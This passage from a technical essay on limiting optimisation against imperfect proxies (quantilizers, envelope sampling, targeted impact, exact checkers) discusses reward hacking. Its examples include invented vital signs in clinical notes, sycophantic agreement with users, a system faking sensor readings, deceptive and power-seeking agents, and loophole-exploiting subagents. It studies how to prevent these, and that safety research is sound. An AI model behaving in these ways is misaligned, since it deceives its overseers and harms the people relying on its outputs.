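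*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to image generators. It compares each image's rank within its batch on the proxy with its average rank on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 40% on the others gets an uncertainty score of 0.55. Training applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images. In the paper's experiments, penalising about 10% of images was enough to prevent reward hacking, and the model learned faster than with a penalty on every image. The method also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model being trained. This helps the model find new kinds of image, but the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

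Disagreement between models can reveal an error only if at least one of them is right. Suppose three models each wrongly approve 1% of outputs. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve the same bad output about once in a million, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises that to at most once in 10,000. If they share a blind spot, all three approve the same bad 1%, and the quantilizer might choose nothing else. Polished but wrong programs could easily be such a blind spot, since they misled several reward models in tests by Gui and colleagues. Designers can test for shared errors by labelling outputs that every model approves, but this is measurement again, and rare failures are just as hard to find.

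### Labelling what an optimiser would find

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, accept that designers need some true labels and ask which outputs to spend them on. Samples from the base distribution rarely contain the outputs that an optimiser would exploit. Their method, *envelope sampling*, looks for those outputs before the final training:

1. Optimise the model against the current proxy.
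2. Sample from this optimised model, keeping more of the outputs to which it gives a low probability.
3. Have experts label the samples.
4. Correct the proxy using the labels, then train the original model against the corrected version.

To construct the envelope, the method calculates the highest probability that any plausible true objective could give each output after optimisation, then samples outputs for labelling in proportion to that probability. This provably minimises the largest density ratio between the models that training might produce and the distribution of labelled outputs. A low ratio means that the final model can't concentrate on outputs the labels hardly covered.

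In one experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The proxy, an AI auditor, rewarded complete notes and so favoured notes with invented vital signs. The researchers labelled only eight notes for each method and used them to rewrite the auditor's instructions.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
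| Trained after labelling ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but quality was barely higher than the original model's. A stronger AI model, not physicians, provided the labels and quality scores.

The other experiment used general-knowledge questions where the user had stated a wrong answer and the proxy rewarded agreement. The model chose between the user's answer and the correct one, and was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation. Training still raised the error rate above 33% after 256 labels on ordinary samples, but the rate was 2.1% after 256 labels on samples from the envelope. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base distribution.

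The theory assumes that the true objective lies within a set distance of the proxy, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say designers usually can't verify. They also prove that if there are K separate kinds of bad output and each label corrects only one kind, designers need roughly K·ln K labels, whatever sampling method they use. A thousand kinds would take several thousand labels. In practice, one label often corrects many similar errors, as the eight clinical notes did.

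Envelope sampling therefore weakens the claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It finds failures by building a model that exploits the proxy and inspecting the results. This is reasonable for clinical notes that nobody will use, but would be much riskier for an agent whose actions take effect before anyone can label them.

### Deriving q from test error

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes calculating q from the proxy's accuracy. Gillen objects to setting q from a hidden cost because designers know neither the cost nor how much of it they can accept. But they can test how well the proxy predicts true value on ordinary actions.

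In this proposal the proxy gives a range of possible values for each action, with a probability density for each value. Its error is the *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the density it gave to the true value. A test on data held back from training provides an upper limit B on the average surprise under the base distribution. Adding a constant C ensures that no action has a negative surprise, so the total can take the place of the hidden cost in Taylor's proof:

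average surprise under the quantilizer + C ≤ (B + C)/q

The agent considers every possible true objective that fits this limit and chooses the policy with the best worst case. This policy is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also leaves out the highest-scoring actions, where the proxy's predictions are too uncertain.

Suppose the predictions are perfectly calibrated bell curves with the same spread. The average surprise is then 0.5 nats above its lowest possible value. At q = 0.1 this excess can rise to 5 nats, which corresponds to a typical miss of 3.2 times the predicted spread. At q = 0.01 the typical miss can be 10 times the spread, which is the whole scale if true values run from 0 to 1 and the spread is 0.1. The possible miss grows as 1/√q, much like the penalty in the correlation guarantee, so even an excellent proxy justifies only mild selection.

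Gillen illustrated the proposal only with toy examples and an invented limit on the error. Gillen set the limit at more than ten times the actual error because theoretical limits for neural networks tend to be that loose. One such limit put a digit classifier's error at no more than about 16%, when it was actually about 1.8%. Held-out data gives tighter limits, but a small sample can miss a few very large surprises, just as it can miss disasters. Gillen has since said that most of these earlier writings don't reflect current views on how difficult alignment is.

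The post also concedes that people will be tempted to exceed the limit. One commenter explained that a little more optimisation always seems likely to bring a gain, each increase does little extra damage, and people may recognise the threshold only after crossing it. Another noted that almost any restraint on an optimiser is the best policy against some set of possible true objectives. Designers therefore choose which errors to prepare for when they choose a method. Each method also requires them to know a fact about the proxy that they may not be able to find out.

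| Method | What designers must know | Could anyone know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin (*Take Goodhart Seriously*) | Roughly where the breaking point is, or the odds of where it might be | Not in advance for rare or hidden failures, and the odds would be a guess |
| Correlation guarantee (Laidlaw and colleagues) | The correlation between proxy and true value under the base distribution | Yes, from a few hundred labels, unless rare disasters account for much of the variance |
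| Worst-case training (Liu and colleagues) | The same correlation | As above, and entering a lower value allows for some error |
| Stopping at an angle (Karwowski and colleagues) | The largest possible angle between proxy and true reward, over everything the agent could do | In small simulations, but elsewhere only if experts can judge unfamiliar behaviour |
| Penalising disagreement (Singha; He and colleagues) | That the proxy is accurate wherever the models or raters agree | Tests can disprove it, but can't rule out a rare shared blind spot |
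| Envelope sampling (Dandapanthula and colleagues) | How far the true objective can lie from the proxy | Usually not, though labels on the samples would reveal some of the larger errors |
| Deriving q from test error (*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*) | A limit on the proxy's average surprise under the base distribution | Yes for ordinary actions, if very large surprises are not hiding outside the test data |

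## When one setting can meet both demands

The limit that protects against harm can conflict with the one that makes a system useful. If the base distribution solves a task with probability s, a quantilizer needs a q of about s or less to solve it nearly every time. If the base distribution causes a disaster with probability d, the disaster rule requires a q of at least d/t, where t is the tolerable risk. A single setting meets both demands only if

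d/t ≤ q ≤ s

Such a setting exists only when d/s is at most t. The ratio d/s is the risk at q = s in the worst case, where every disaster scores above the solutions. The table compares two tasks with the same disaster rate and a tolerance of one in 10,000.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution solves the task (s) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Base distribution causes a disaster (d) | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
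| Smallest safe q (d/t) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Largest q that solves the task nearly every time | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Worst-case risk at that q (d/s) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Does a setting meet both demands? | Yes | No |

For the easier task, designers should choose a q of one in 10,000. Any smaller q raises the possible risk without solving the task more often.

Designers could accept a lower success rate on the harder task. At the smallest safe q, the quantilizer solves the task about once in 1,000 runs, with a risk of disaster of up to one in 10,000 per run. But if every run takes effect, 1,000 runs bring an average of one success and up to 0.1 disasters, the same ratio as before. At any q above s, the success rate is about s/q and the risk is at most d/q, so changing q can't improve the worst-case number of disasters per success. To improve it, designers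 have to change the base distribution, the proxy or the task.

Showing that d is as low as one in a billion is also hard, because sampling alone would require about three billion outputs, all harmless. Ordinary human decisions have something like that record, since people make billions of them a day and tend to notice the worst results, but a new model that imitates people does not.

### When disasters do not score highest

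The condition is less strict if only some disasters score well. Let h be the share of disasters that score above the quantilizer's cutoff. The risk at q = s is then

h · d/s

If a plan's score is independent of whether it is disastrous, h equals s and the risk stays at d. The harder task would then have the same risk as the base distribution, one in a billion. It would still meet the tolerance if up to one in a thousand disastrous plans scored above the cutoff.

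The deceptive AI that Jermyn imagined, posing as a brilliant biologist, might well score that highly. According to *Embedded Agency*, any large and varied enough set of options will contain some that work against the selector in this way, and such failures are likely to appear at higher levels of optimisation than the other forms of Goodhart's law. Tests at q = 0.01 may therefore tell us little about h at one in 100 million.

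Designers could estimate h from a collection of known disasters. If 3,000 typical ones all scored below the cutoff, the designers could be 95% confident that h was below one in a thousand. But they would have to invent or simulate most of the collection, and the disasters that people can think of may not be typical.

### Choosing a base distribution

Taylor et al. describe the main problem with quantilizers in similar terms. Designers need a distribution that is safe to sample from, but whose top 1% will probably solve the task.

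Random behaviour meets the safety half of this requirement. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. In their model, catastrophe results from competence, so a superintelligent robot maximising a randomly chosen reward function would be far more dangerous. It would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

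It therefore matters whether a random base distribution covers movements or outcomes. With random movements, s is tiny. If one sequence of motor commands in 10³⁰ makes coffee, meeting a tolerance of one in 10,000 requires a disaster rate below one in 10³⁴. With random outcomes, the problem is a high d. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules that tend to seek power, when their base distribution is uniform over the available outcomes. Suppose an agent can reach 1,000 outcomes, and 900 require it to take control of some resource. For a goal that has nothing to do with that resource, about nine of the ten best outcomes will require control of it. A 0.01-quantilizer would then take control about 90% of the time. The base distribution would do so just as often, so d is far too high even before any optimisation.

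The distribution of human behaviour is a more promising choice, because people solve many tasks and rarely cause disasters. Nobody can write this distribution down, so designers would have to approximate it, for example with Jermyn's language model prompted to write as a good person. That prompt is imperfect, because it would also fit a person who only believes they are good.

Asking for an unusually capable person makes the base distribution more capable, which should raise s but may also raise d. The change helps only if s grows by a larger factor than d. In one of Jermyn's examples, the model plays a biologist who invents a very beneficial technology that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Suppose the new prompt raises s for the harder task from one in 100 million to one in 100,000, and raises d from one in a billion to one in ten million. The ratio of d to s then falls from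 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, which is still a hundred times the tolerance.

Some apparent improvements come from earlier selection, as when developers retrain a model on its own best outputs. If they keep the top thousandth, s for the harder task rises to 1 in 100,000, but d may also rise a thousandfold, which leaves d/s at 1 in 10. A prompt can also add hidden selection. A commenter on Jermyn's post noted that if the training data include rewards, as game records often do, designers can ask the model for play in the top 5%. That amounts to a quantilizer with q = 0.05. If they then apply a q of 0.05 to the results, some actions could become 400 times more likely than in the original data, although the visible setting allows only a factor of 20.

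Training on better examples can do more, because it adds information about which plans work. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, worked solutions helped models solve more problems, but the experiment did not measure disasters, so it is evidence only about s. Carey's experiments varied q but used the same human games throughout, so they don't show what a better base distribution would achieve.

Designers could also build a base distribution that favours low-impact actions, which would not require modelling people. This lowers d if the impact measure is sound. It also lowers s for any task whose solution has large effects, such as curing a disease.

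### Limiting impact in a chosen domain

Taylor proposed targeted-impact quantilizing to get around this problem. According to MIRI, designers would specify a restricted domain and require the agent to have low impact only there. They might then gain much of the benefit of maximising without a proportionate increase in harm.

Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from, because the condition at the end of Taylor's argument looked identical to the one for an ordinary quantilizer. If both conditions apply to whole plans, the doubt is justified, since the same limit on the same plans gives the same agent. One way to make the idea work is to apply the limit only to a plan's effects in the protected domain:

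- Ordinary quantilizing: P(plan) ≤ B(plan)/q
- Targeted impact: P(protected effects) ≤ B(protected effects)/q

Here B(protected effects) is the total base probability of all plans with those effects. The formulas look the same, but under targeted impact the agent can choose freely among plans that affect the protected domain in the same way.

Suppose an agent has to design a battery. Each plan combines a design with some conduct, such as buying materials and contacting people. One design in 100 million works, and one pattern of conduct in 1 billion is disastrous. An ordinary quantilizer with q = s could raise the risk of disaster to 1 in 10. A targeted quantilizer could draw its conduct from the base distribution, search for the best design without limit, and keep the risk at 1 in 1 billion.

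This relaxes the trade-off, but only if every disaster comes from the agent's conduct. If the best-scoring battery explodes after a year, the limit gives no protection, because the agent still chooses designs as an ordinary maximiser would. The agent must also predict its protected effects correctly, or a hard search will favour designs whose side effects the agent has underestimated. The risk therefore shifts to where the agent's designers draw the boundary and to the agent's predictions about it.

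That boundary can be hard to place. Taylor et al. give the example of a system that builds a house for a homeless family. It should leave the neighbours' houses alone but improve the family's life, which is a large effect. A simple penalty on impact might lead the system to build the house and then keep its owner out. Taylor et al. suggest treating the consequences of achieving the goal as intended and other effects as side effects. This division is imperfect, since a badly designed house may collapse on its owner, which would count as intended, and spending money on materials is a side effect most people would accept.

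*High impact from low impact* proposes a different approach, in which two low-impact agents each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid. Each agent must assume that the other's answer will never arrive. Giving the correct coordinate then counts as low impact, because the laser would miss anyway, but the two coordinates together save the planet. Armstrong and Levinstein call such arrangements "targeted loopholes". The post acknowledges that an agent could create another agent that behaves well under the false assumption and badly in reality. A reader also objected that the first agent would surely give some probability to people getting the missing coordinate another way.

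### Splitting the task into mild steps

Splitting a task into several mildly optimised steps can also make a failing case pass, depending on where the disasters come from. Suppose the harder task has four steps, the base distribution gets each one right once in 100 tries, and designers apply q = 0.01 at each step. The total selection is still 26.6 bits, or 6.6 bits per step, and the complete solution still becomes 100 million times more likely.

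If each disaster comes from a single bad step, the risk is much lower. The four steps share the total base rate of one in a billion, and selection multiplies each step's share by at most 100, so the total risk is at most one in ten million, well within the tolerance. Selecting among complete plans at q = s could have raised the risk of the same disasters to one in ten.

If a disaster needs a particular combination of steps, the four factors of 100 multiply and the worst-case risk is 1 in 10 again. Splitting therefore relaxes the trade-off only for harms that occur within one step, not for those that build up across steps. It also assumes that each step's disaster rate stays the same in the situations that earlier steps create. That assumption fails in Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulation, where glucose levels drift.

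Designers worried about harmful combinations of choices can select among complete plans with a larger q, though the agent will perform somewhat worse. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each worth between 0 and 1 point, with all values equally likely. Choosing from the top eighth each time earns 1.88 points on average, but can make a harmful pair 64 times as likely. Choosing from the top eighth of pairs earns 1.67 points on average and makes a harmful pair at most 8 times as likely. Selecting among complete plans also requires many examples. With the 3,835 games of Hopper that Carey used, the strongest possible selection was to copy the single best game.

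An overseer that reviews each step, as in MONA, might also catch a harmful combination as it develops, but only if it recognises where the steps are leading. The learned verifiers that Yu and colleagues tested were often poor judges of partial solutions.

### A proxy closer to the goal

A better proxy leaves s and d unchanged but can lower h, the share of disasters that outscore the cutoff. Taylor et al. show how this might work with a system that has to put a sandwich in a room. It observes the room through a camera, a scale and a button that a person presses. A printed photograph of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a person tricked into pressing the button would together satisfy a proxy based on current readings. A better proxy would also depend on what the system could observe later, since moving the camera would expose the photograph.

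The system could still defeat this proxy by feeding its sensors a virtual world that contains a sandwich. To prevent that, the researchers suggest taking earlier moments into account, because just before it entered the virtual world, the system could have looked at the room and found no sandwich.

They think a system is more likely to build such a fake when the real task is very hard. The d/s condition gives the same result. If one plan in a million fools the sensors and one in ten really makes a sandwich, even a proxy that prefers the fakes does little harm at q = 0.1. If only one plan in a billion achieves the real task, the fakes outnumber the solutions a thousand to one. Removing an exploit helps, but harder tasks leave more room for rare exploits that designers haven't noticed.

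Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information a proxy would need to be safe under unlimited optimisation. In their model, a message from the designers conveys the proxy, and its length in bits must be at least

(1/A) · KL(V†‖V₀₊)

A is the *attainability*, the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. V† is the lowest acceptable performance, and V₀₊ is roughly the performance of an agent that maximises a meaningless reward. The KL term treats V† and V₀₊ as the probabilities of heads for two biased coins, and is about 4 bits if V† is 0.5 and V₀₊ is 0.001. The proxy then needs at least 4 million bits of information about the true objective if the attainability is one in a million, and at least 4 trillion if it is one in a trillion. The requirement is this large because the agent may be unable to reach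 any given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many of them.

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences have much more structure. Someone who objects to one house burning down will object to most other houses burning down, and a proxy that captures this can cover many outcomes with little information. So the theorem gives stronger support to the claim that safe proxies are hard to specify than to any particular number of bits needed to specify them.

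Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, limiting an agent's capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. So one setting can meet both demands even with an imperfect proxy, although designers still have to find it.

### Exact checkers

In some fields, a checker can completely settle whether an answer meets a formal statement. The proof language Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Unless Lean has a bug, no amount of search will produce an accepted proof of a false statement, so designers don't have to limit optimisation to keep out wrong proofs. This is partly why OpenAI could set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem and still trust the answer.

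Exact checking also makes rare successes usable. Brown and colleagues found a gap between generating correct answers and picking them out, which a perfect checker would have closed.

The remaining error lies in the statement. Fermat's last theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone forgets to write "positive", then 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ disproves the statement and Lean will accept the disproof. A system asked to prove or disprove the statement would find this answer long before anything interesting. A mathematician would notice the mistake at once, but mistakes are harder to notice in a formal specification for a large program, which may run to thousands of lines. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

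Even when the statement is correct, Lean checks only the resulting proof. It doesn't check what agents do while searching for one, which may include running code, using computers and communicating with one another. Proof search is therefore a natural use for targeted impact. The agents can search for proofs at full strength, provided that their other behaviour stays within strict limits and nothing leaves the system until Lean has accepted it.

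Exact checkers relax the trade-off more than any other improvement to the proxy, but they work only for goals that someone can state formally. Nobody has formally stated what makes a house good or a cancer treatment safe. Designers can use exact checks on parts of those tasks, such as the load calculations for a roof or the software that controls a drug pump, but they must still limit optimisation for the rest.
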